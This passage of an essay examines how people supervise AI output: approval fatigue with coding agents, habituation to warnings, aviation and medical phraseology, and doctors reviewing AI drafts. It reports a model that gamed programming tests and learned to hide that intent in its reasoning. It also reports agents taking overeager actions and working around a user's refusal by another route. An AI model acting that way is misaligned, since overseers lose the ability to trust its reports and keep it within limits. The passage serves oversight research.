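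Checking less can also be reasonable. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, engineering models of monitoring assume that people consult a source of information more when it is more valuable to them and easier to reach. If checking an invoice costs £1 of the clerk's time and a wrong payment costs £50 to put right, a check that always finds the error is worth making only if the chance of an error is above 2%. A clerk who mostly stops checking a system with a 1% error rate is therefore being sensible. This reasoning doesn't fit the simulator very well, because the people who neglected their gauges did no better at the joystick or the fuel tanks and so don't seem to have gained anything.

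The steady program was predictable in a fairly useless way. Participants could learn how often it failed, but unlike the workers who learned Marvin's error boundary, they had no rule for telling which faults it would miss. A supervisor who knows how often a program fails, but not where, has a reason to relax and no guidance about when to pay closer attention.

Workload also matters. In the second of the 1993 experiments, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the program's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability was steady. Clerks rarely have only one task, so an employer may have to bring their attention back deliberately. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a way to do this for people who defend computer networks. Its system would handle more alerts by itself when the operator was overloaded, but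 would regularly send some back for compulsory human review. The paper doesn't test its main claim, but its design varies the reviewer's routine without making the machine less reliable.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports something like the green light in a study of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. The research team included Pattie Maes, who defended software agents in the 1997 debates. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the experiment that followed, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that passed all the automatic checks.

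Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were highly confident when they missed them. Most had made some effort to check the work, but some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others found evidence of it and misread it. The experiment varied whether failures were visible, so it doesn't show whether a steadier agent makes people less careful. It suggests that people may accept a routine sign of success instead of checking the substance of the work.

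### Warnings that people stop seeing

People respond less and less to a stimulus that keeps repeating without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*. This is part of why a fixed format is efficient, as it was for Trouvain's blind students with the spoken hyphens. But people also tend to respond less to a warning that looks the same every time.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, studied habituation to security warnings with functional MRI, which uses blood flow as a sign of brain activity. When people saw a warning for the second time, activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically, and it kept falling after that. The researchers then designed a *polymorphic* warning, which changes its appearance. In two experiments, one with brain imaging and one that tracked the mouse cursor, people habituated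 to it far less than to a conventional warning.

A single scanner session doesn't represent everyday work well, so in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people over five days. People habituated to warnings across the working week, but throughout it they habituated less to warnings whose appearance changed.

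Less activity in the visual areas doesn't prove that someone has ignored a warning, since a familiar sign may take less effort to recognise. Behaviour outside the laboratory is stronger evidence. In *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks. Those shown standard warnings heeded them substantially less as time went on. People whose warnings kept changing appearance also became less careful, but much more slowly, and their adherence was still high at the end.

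This evidence is a problem for predictability of form, because irregularity helped. Habituation may also spread from one message to another. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues point out that interface guidelines call for a consistent look, so ordinary notifications and security warnings resemble each other. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of notifications may therefore be habituated to a warning they have never seen. The researchers propose a brain-imaging experiment to measure this and report no result, but their reasoning also applies to the invoice table. If "Reason for difference: NOT FOUND" has the same type, colour and position as "Reason for difference: delivery charge", the clerk may overlook both.

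Changing the look of every warning gets people to look again, but the new colour or shape doesn't tell them whether this warning deserves more attention than the last. Three weeks may also be too short for people to get used to the changes themselves. A clerk who handles invoices for years might start clicking away the different-looking boxes too. Showing fewer warnings, and making the serious ones look different from the trivial ones, would still use a change in appearance to get people's attention, but it would also show them which warnings are serious.

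### How often people approve an agent's requests

AI agents have made habituation an everyday problem because many ask for permission before each step. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it put the figure at 93% and blamed "approval fatigue". In both posts, Anthropic argues for a feature that replaces most of the requests with an automated check, so it has an interest in showing that people approve carelessly.

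A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. To test whether reviewers catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

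The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People stopped only 6 of the commands it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

These testers had no project of their own to lose, and may have cared less about a strange command in a test environment than they would have at work. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner than careful readers, which would explain some of the decline. The automated check also did less well on a small set of real cases, where an earlier version missed 17% of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted inside the company. Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, the switch is "arguably a regression". Even so, a reviewer who approves about 19 in 20 obviously dangerous commands provides little supervision.

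The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. A rejected plan may only mean that the user would prefer a different approach, so the gap between 39% and 3% exaggerates the difference in vigilance. But plans also arrive less often, differ more from one another, and show what the agent is trying to do before it acts. In Dragan's terms, they are more legible than a stream of single commands.

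*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust it more. Refusing can be tiring too. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

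Sometimes reading a request carefully wouldn't have helped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and their users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, people had set the agent to run without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py has regular wording and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the user can't see.

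If fatigue were the whole explanation, fewer requests should lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested something close to this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

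The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan compared whole designs that differed in several respects, so the experiment doesn't show why fewer requests went with worse decisions. People who had set their own rules may have felt that they had already done their careful thinking. Eighteen requests are also probably too few to cause the fatigue that sets in after 50. The result does show that reducing interruptions from software isn't enough to make people supervise well.

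### Polish that hides doubt

A consistent, polished answer can also hide signs of uncertainty that a rougher one would show. If a colleague gave a different explanation for the £160 each time someone asked, the clerk would become suspicious. An AI system may be just as unsure, but it shows the clerk only one answer, which looks like all its others. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) give an example of the variation a single answer can hide in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. When they asked Gemini, Google's model, whether some clothes matched, it said not really, but when they asked whether the clothes went well with each other, it called them a fairly standard casual combination.

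Blind people who use AI to describe images can't compare the description with the picture. Many already run a photo through several apps to see whether the answers match. Researchers built a tool that does this for them. It has three models describe an image three times each, then presents the nine descriptions as a plain list or combines them. The combined version includes a summary under three fixed headings, for points where the models' descriptions matched, points where they conflicted, and details that came from only one model.

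Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried each format on three images and had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable. The images were deliberately hard, including blurry photographs, a map and some that raised questions of taste.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Flags on incorrect claims (total) | 7 | 42 | 63 |
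| Flags on speculative claims (total) | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Mistaken flags (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Seeing the variation led people to flag about five times as many claims. Mistaken flags rose from 5 to 13 but fell from 21% to 11% of the total, so people's flags were more often correct. Part of the increase in flags is expected, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. The study counted only the errors people caught, so it can't show what proportion they missed.

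When people judged a single description, their most common reason for doubting it was a lack of detail, followed by tentative wording. One participant trusted a description of a bar chart because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be" and "sounded more factual", but that chart was among the images with the most factual errors. When people had several descriptions to compare, they mostly stopped relying on tone and looked for disagreement, which prompted 112 of the 118 flags in the combined version.

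Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of error. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Models that share a weakness can agree on something false, and a note that all nine descriptions agree would then make the false claim look certain.

This study doesn't count against a predictable format. Participants mostly disliked the raw variety, and 13 of the 15 found the list of nine too much to take in, particularly by ear. Eleven gave the summary, which always has the same headings, their top ranking. Several participants found it ambiguous or confusing when the tool described a claim as "moderately supported", and most preferred a percentage or the names of the models that agreed. Many expert screen-reader users want a steady voice, and 14 of the 15 blind and low-vision users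 in this study wanted to know where the content varied. These preferences are compatible, because a consistent presentation makes the variations easier to find.

### A tidier record of the same behaviour

Developers can also train a model to produce output that looks more regular, which may change what the model reports without changing what it does. Current models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and people or monitoring software can read it for signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested what happens when training penalises a model for what it writes in this reasoning.

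In a study by Baker and colleagues, a model sometimes cheated on programming tasks during training by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and its reasoning often showed this. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to hide its intent but went on cheating. Anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it was behaving much better. The researchers therefore recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

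The experiment didn't compare free language with a form, and the same penalty would presumably have made a form unreliable too. A field labelled "Shortcuts taken" would soon have filled up with "NONE". But the example shows that pressure on how a record reads can remove the information the supervisor most needs. A form's design applies some of that pressure, because it has room only for what the designer thought to ask. Suppose the invoice system couldn't open the purchase order and compared the invoice with last month's order instead. It might well mention this in free-running notes, but the table would show "Ordered: £4,150" as usual, with no sign that the figure came from last month's order.

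Even without such a penalty, a model may leave a shortcut out of its readable reasoning, so reasoning that mentions no shortcut doesn't prove the model took none. Fluent explanations can also persuade a reviewer who would otherwise object. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code reads only the user's requests and the actions the agent is trying to take. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent couldn't argue its way past the check. Adding that prose and the results of earlier steps made the check worse at catching overeager actions.

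Reading a model's reasoning and checking its actions catch different failures. A dangerous command can expose a problem that the model's written reasoning leaves out, and the reasoning may reveal the purpose of commands that look harmless individually. For the clerk, this is a reason to keep the system's unpolished notes one click away from the table. Models generally need to reason before they fill in a form anyway, so the notes take little extra computation. The clerk should use them to look for problems but still check the purchase order every time.

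### What should stay fixed and what should vary

Variation helped people in several of these studies, but supervisors can use it to decide where to look only when it reflects the facts. The security warning changed because its designer chose to vary it. The image summaries varied because the models disagreed, and a failed test appeared in the coding study because the code was broken.

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal can tell:

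$$\text{odds of an error after a signal} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{no error})}$$

If 10 of the clerk's 200 recommendations are wrong, the odds of an error start at 10 to 190, or about 5%. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" appears on all 200, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same. Changing the line's colour every day doesn't affect them either. Suppose instead that a flag appears on 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 12 of the 190 right ones. The fraction is nearly 13, and a flagged recommendation has a 40% chance of being wrong. The clerk can find 8 of the 10 errors by checking the 20 flagged invoices.

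An output can be predictable in form and meaning and still surprise the person checking it. The flag should always appear in the same place and mean the same thing, such as that two runs of the system gave different answers. Whether it appears should depend entirely on the invoice, so that the clerk learns something from both a flag and its absence. The same principle could apply to permission requests, where *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo.

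A good flag also gives people a reason to stop checking the unflagged items. In the example, the 180 unflagged recommendations contain only 2 errors, about 1%, and the clerk will soon learn to approve them unread. If an update later makes the flag less reliable, those errors could multiply without the table looking any different. To catch this, someone would have to keep checking a few randomly chosen unflagged invoices against the orders.

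## What do closely supervised professions do with their own language?

People also give up natural speech when somebody else has to catch their mistakes. Employers and regulators make pilots, hospital doctors and intelligence analysts use set phrases, a set order, or words with official definitions. Everyone already knows these professionals are human, so any benefit must come from the standardized language itself and not from discouraging anthropomorphism.

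### Air traffic control

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for what pilots and controllers say over the radio. They must use ICAO's standard phrases in every situation for which it has specified them, and may use plain language only when no standard phrase will do. They give most numbers digit by digit, and say "niner" instead of "nine" so that listeners don't mistake it for "five".

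An instruction to change altitude goes through four steps:

1. The controller says the aircraft's call sign, the action and the value. For example, "easy six nine four one" might hear that it should descend to flight level 110, which is roughly 11,000 feet.
2. The pilot repeats the instruction and adds the call sign. This is the *readback*.
3. The controller compares the readback with the instruction, a step called *hearback*.
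4. If the two differ, the controller corrects the pilot, who reads the instruction back again.

In a real recording of this exchange, the pilot answered "descending flight level one three zero easy six nine four one". If nobody had noticed, the plane would have levelled off about 2,000 feet higher than the controller intended. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes software that caught the error by extracting the command and the number from the controller's instruction and the pilot's reply and comparing them. Standard phrasing makes that comparison easy for both software and a busy controller.

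The pilot doesn't have to repeat every word. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes another monitoring system, treats a readback as correct if the wording differs but the call sign, altitude, type of approach and runway all match. In one of its examples, a readback was wrong because the pilot turned "heading 330" into "30" and added a digit to the call sign. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) treats filler words as harmless too, but a pilot who repeats "turn left" without the heading has left out essential information.

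Some of these rules followed fatal accidents. In March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The controller had given a KLM crew the route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The co-pilot read back the route and added something like "we are now at take-off", a phrase with no agreed meaning. The controller apparently understood that the plane was waiting at the end of the runway, and replied "OK". The plane was already accelerating. The controller then told the crew to stand by, but another radio call at the same moment partly drowned this out. Pilots and controllers now say "take off" only when giving, repeating or cancelling permission to do so, and say "departure" the rest of the time.

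The aviation safety article *Non-Standard Phraseology* calls loose wording a frequent cause of accidents and incidents, or a contributor to them. The 2011 *Pilots/Air Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed pilots and controllers about where departures from standard wording cause misunderstandings. Such reports can show how an informal phrase goes wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because few people report an informal exchange that went well.

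Readback also has weaknesses. *ATCion* (2026) tested visual aids for pilots and found an average readback accuracy of 85% to 90% for messages of up to four terms and 49% to 79% for longer ones, depending on the condition. A standard format evidently doesn't make a long instruction easy to remember. The controller can also mishear the reply. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, lists "hearer expectation" among the long-standing problems of radio communication, alongside readback and hearback errors. A controller who has heard thousands of correct readbacks may hear a wrong one as correct, much as the accounts clerk may see "PAY" and move on.

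### Why pilots keep plain language

ICAO's *Manual of Radiotelephony* (2007) acknowledges that standard phrases can't cover every situation. A pilot with a sick passenger and a cracked windscreen, for example, has to be able to explain the problem. All Clear's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide* therefore tells radio users to be ready to switch to plain language and to keep it clear and concise.

Plain language can fail when people need it. In January 1990, an Avianca airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The crew had told controllers they were running out of fuel but never declared an emergency, which would have given them immediate priority. The official investigation listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. More recently, IATA's *Improving English Radiotelephony Communication Efficiency under Non routine situations* warned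 that language problems can arise quickly in emergencies, and proposed standard phrases for common emergencies and training based on realistic scenarios. These measures would help, but some events will always fall outside the list, so crews also need practice at explaining things plainly.

### Handing over a hospital patient

When one hospital doctor finishes a shift, another has to take over patients they may never have met. I-PASS is a format for that conversation, and its name is a mnemonic for five parts, which MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* spells out. A doctor handing over a child with asthma might use them like this:

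1. *Illness severity.* The child is stable at the moment but could get worse.
2. *Patient summary.* She came in this morning, and has needed less oxygen since noon.
3. *Action list.* Examine her again at ten o'clock.
4. *Situation awareness and contingency plans.* If her breathing gets faster, repeat the inhaler and call the senior doctor.
5. *Synthesis by receiver.* The incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions.

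The doctors follow a fixed order but describe the patient in ordinary sentences. The report is legible in Dragan's sense because the most urgent fact comes first. The last step resembles a pilot's readback, but restating a case in one's own words takes more understanding than repeating a number.

Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in paediatric training programmes at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compares error rates before and after the change, across 10,740 admissions.

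| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that staff couldn't have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Unpreventable harm, in the last row, hardly changed, though it should have fallen as well if the hospitals had simply admitted healthier patients or recorded less. Handovers still took around two and a half minutes per patient.

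The study can't show that the format was responsible for the improvement. Soon's *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?* (2026), a software vendor's review of the evidence, points out that the researchers didn't assign hospitals at random and had no control group over the same period. Besides the mnemonic, the programme included communication training, senior doctors who observed handovers, and a campaign to keep the new habits going. *I-PASS reduces medical errors during patient handoffs* reports that the share of junior doctors who said they had received handover training rose from 60.3% to 98.9%. The same training with no fixed order might have achieved most of the improvement.

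The results by hospital also suggest some caution. Across the nine hospitals, doctors included all the required elements more often, both in writing and in speech, but errors fell significantly at only six. Some of the other three may have been too small to show an effect, or people may have been filling in the form without communicating any better. A later study extended I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including some for adults, where it cut adverse events by almost half, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you*.

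### Words with official probabilities

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists often have to say how likely something is, and their readers base important decisions on those judgments. Both professions have given ordinary words official meanings. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, defines seven ranges of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). A second set of terms, such as "probable" for "likely", covers the same ranges. Analysts who mix the two sets in one report must note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

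The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale for likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of 66% to 100%, so everything "very likely" is also "likely".

The official meanings differ from one another and from what readers assume. The table compares them with an older British intelligence scale and with the ranges that best fitted American readers' own usage. The British scale and the American ranges both come from *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015).

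| Phrase | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC | American readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | 90–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | 66–100% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | 0–33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely (UK: "highly unlikely") | 5–20% | under 10% | 0–10% | 0–15% |

Publishing a scale does little to change how people read the words. Ho and colleagues studied British and Australian readers of IPCC sentences who had access to the official table, and only about a quarter of the readers' best estimates fell within the official range. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages, with readers taking the words to mean something closer to 50% than the scientists intended. According to Fordham University's news site, Fordham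 Now, most people put "very likely" at around 70%, when it officially means at least 90%.

Putting the numbers next to the words helped in every sample. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how close the numbers need to be. They showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the authors had in mind. They scored each answer by its overlap with the official range:

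$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_1, U_2) - \max(L_1, L_2)}{\max(U_1, U_2) - \min(L_1, L_2)}$$

$L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends of each range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges overlap by 10 points out of a total span of 19, or 53%.

| How readers could see the official numbers | Average overlap | Best estimate within official range |
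|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| In a table, by clicking a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up, by pointing at the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. The clerk would probably consult a legend at the bottom of the screen no more often.

Professional training may not solve the problem either. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters who had learned to associate certain phrases with certain numbers, but were as inconsistent as other people when the context changed. Ulmer and colleagues describe two causes: people take the same word to mean a higher probability when an event is common, or when its consequences are severe. "Niner" and "flight level" have almost no everyday meaning to interfere with their technical one, unlike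 "likely", which readers have used since childhood. A code may therefore work better if its terms look a little odd, though none of these experiments tested that.

Intelligence analysts often resist numbers because numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. One opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls the official scale restrictive and says analysts seldom use it. But Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)" between 2004 and 2011. Its analysts objected at first, then got used to the numbers.

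Both scales separate probability from the quality of the evidence. In the US directive, "high confidence" means that an analyst has good grounds for a judgement, and the phrase can't appear in the same sentence as a word like "likely". The distinction would also help the accounts clerk, because "Confidence: HIGH" could mean that the invoice is almost certainly correct or that the system read every relevant document.

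### How language models use the same words

A model's "likely" is useful only if the model uses the word roughly as the reader does and its "likely" answers are right about as often as the word implies. Recent studies have tested each condition.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign numbers to 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave higher numbers, except for fixed points such as "impossible". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Someone who reads that a duplicate payment is "unlikely" may therefore think the risk is lower than the model meant.

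The researchers also checked whether each model was consistent. They gave it a percentage, asked for a matching phrase, and later asked what percentage that phrase stood for. A model that called 30% "unlikely" and then translated "unlikely" as 20% would be off by 10 points. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models averaged more than 26, worse than the 25 they would have averaged by answering 50% every time.

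A model can pass that test and still use "almost certain" for false claims. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the values people assign to 115 expressions to compare the certainty of models' phrases with whether their answers were right. The phrases distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school maths.

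Duan and colleagues then used each model's record to calculate how often it was right when it used each phrase. If the clerk's system writes "likely" on 100 recommendations and 90 turn out to be right, "likely" means about 90% for that system. This made the phrases a better guide to errors, but each percentage applies only to one model on one kind of task, and an update could change it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead trains models to choose phrases that convey their confidence as people usually understand those phrases.

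### Warnings that don't sound like the radio

Pilots have to pick out a spoken cockpit warning from their own conversation and the voices on the radio. If the warning sounds like an air traffic controller, the crew may take a moment to realise that it comes from their own aircraft and is about the ground ahead. One solution is to use a voice that couldn't be mistaken for a person's, and some proposals for robotic AI voices are based on the same idea.

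The psycholinguist Carol Simpson studied synthetic cockpit speech for NASA, starting with airliners in *Synthesized Voice Approach Callouts for Air Transport Operations* (1980). *Comparison of Voice Types for Helicopter Voice Warning Systems* (Simpson, Marchionda-Frost and Navarro, 1984) reports the most relevant results. Pilots preferred directly synthesized speech to a digitally encoded recording of a woman's voice, but the type of voice made no difference to how well they flew. Like the preferences of expert screen-reader users, this shows that trained listeners may choose a machine voice for work, but not that the voice makes them safer. The recording also went through the speech compression of the early 1980s, so pilots may have disliked the encoding more than the human voice.

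Later aircraft suggest that a warning mainly needs to stand out. The F-18 used a recording of a woman with a strong Southern accent. In Speech Technology's *The Voice of the F-18 Is Female, Southern, and Not a Professional*, a Navy pilot recalls that the voice got his attention because most voices on the radio were male. That contrast would disappear as more women spoke on the radio, whereas a synthetic voice would still have stood out. Yet AOPA's *The people behind the voices in your cockpit* reports that several avionics companies have gone on recording human voices, often by asking whoever worked nearby.

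### What carries over to a supervised AI system

Air traffic control combines four features that the other professions have only in part: a small vocabulary with agreed meanings, a fixed order, a step in which the receiver confirms the message, and the option to switch to plain language. I-PASS has the fixed order and the confirmation but not the fixed vocabulary. The probability scales have only the vocabulary, and the researchers found the most misunderstanding there. This is weak evidence that confirmation matters, since the professions differ in many other ways, but it makes sense because a reader who misinterprets "likely" gets no reply from the author to correct the mistake.

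The strongest evidence is for the narrowest measure, printing numbers beside probability words, which researchers tested by randomly assigning readers to different formats. Nobody has run a comparable trial of natural speech against standard phrases in real air traffic. The I-PASS study changed the format and the training together, so its results can't be attributed to the format alone.

These codes also depend on training both the sender and the receiver. Pilots and controllers have to learn the phrases before they may use the radio, and the doctors in the I-PASS study had lessons and were observed. A new clerk given an unexplained set of fields has had no such training and might guess what "NOT FOUND" means, as IPCC readers guessed at "likely".

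People trained in a code usually understand it and do what they say they will. When a pilot reads back "one one zero", the controller can reasonably assume that the pilot has understood the instruction and will set that altitude. A language model, however, can repeat "hold invoice 2291" perfectly and still pay the invoice. Its readback would be more convincing if ordinary software produced it from the pending payment order instead of from the model's description of what it was about to do.

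Even a perfect readback shows only that the pilot heard the message correctly. If the controller gives the wrong altitude, the pilot will accurately repeat the wrong altitude. Controllers can check a readback against what they meant to say, but the clerk often can't tell whether an invoice is right without opening the order.

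## What should AI output look like when a person must approve it?

When a patient messages a doctor through an online portal, an AI system may draft the reply, which the doctor then edits or sends unchanged. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The patient wants a clear and kind answer, but the doctor also needs to find anything wrong with the draft.

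### What doctors let through

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One got the name of a medicine wrong, and another gave outdated advice about Covid vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave a parent information about stomach viruses when the child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

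The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits, so at least a fifth must have edited a draft but left its error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly counted these doctors as careful.

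Only five doctors flagged the reply about the sick child. The reply probably read smoothly, because the problem was a missing diagnosis. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI system and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, as steady automation did in the flight simulator.

All the doctors reviewed drafts of the same kind, so the study can't show that fluent prose caused them to miss errors. It also doesn't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes if they had written the replies themselves.

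Evidence from real messages is a little more encouraging. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to look for errors in the drafts for 1,570 messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, against 0.69 for the ones they discarded, so the clinicians were evidently screening out many bad drafts. But a few subtle omissions were slightly more common in the drafts they used. Failures to escalate a patient's care, for example, were 1.1 percentage points more common. In 132 drafts that is only one or two messages, which could easily be chance, though it fits what happened in the simulation.

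Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". The AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the doctor's editing work.

A draft's wording can also steer the person who edits it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners who revised AI-written audio descriptions. One draft misstated which part of a neuron was circled, and only 2 of 15 editors revised that phrase. Most editors did restore a missing instruction in another draft, so people can notice omissions when the source makes them obvious.

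### Structured drafts in medicine

Radiologists have long had an alternative to prose, a form that lists each possible finding with a grade for its severity. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for eight readers to report on the same 35 chest X-rays: writing their own text, filling in a form, and correcting a form that an AI system had already completed. Six expert radiologists supplied the reference answers. In the table, an agreement score of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

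| | Free text | Empty form | Form completed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts (κ) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Time spent looking at the report | 11 s | 5 s | 4 s |

The form by itself more than halved reporting time and left accuracy about the same. Adding the AI's suggestions made the readers more accurate, especially the novices. This is good evidence that forms speed up reporting, but much of the saving probably came from readers choosing grades instead of composing sentences. A form would save less time for a clerk who only reads what an AI system has written.

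The study also provides little evidence about catching errors. The AI system scored 0.81 by itself, so the readers would have agreed with the experts more closely if they had accepted every suggestion. A format that encouraged blind acceptance would therefore have looked like an improvement.

In the empty version of the form, every finding started at "none" or "normal", so a reader who forgot one would have reported it as healthy. Starting the fields on an approval screen at "NOT CHECKED" would make such omissions visible.

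Radiologists also seem to prefer structured reports. In *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, 15 of 18 radiologists rated a structured report with standard terms "very clear", and only one said the same of a free-text report. But they belonged to the panel developing the template, and they compared only one pair of reports.

Neither study included a narrative written by AI. A direct test would give doctors the same AI findings, with the same errors, either as sentences or in a form, and count how many errors they missed in each format.

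Software developers already work with both formats. A coding agent typically describes its work in prose, and the developer can also see exactly which lines changed. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73.9% of practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes themselves, and 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee stepped in whenever an agent claimed to have done something without showing the changes.

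### A request to delete old records

A request to delete files is a good test case for approval because a mistaken deletion may be permanent. Among the practitioners who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. Two thirds were also less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. But fewer than half said they read requests carefully, and a third said they skimmed them, so requests have to make the important facts easy to find.

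Suppose the accounts clerk has asked an AI agent to tidy the supplier list. The agent might write:

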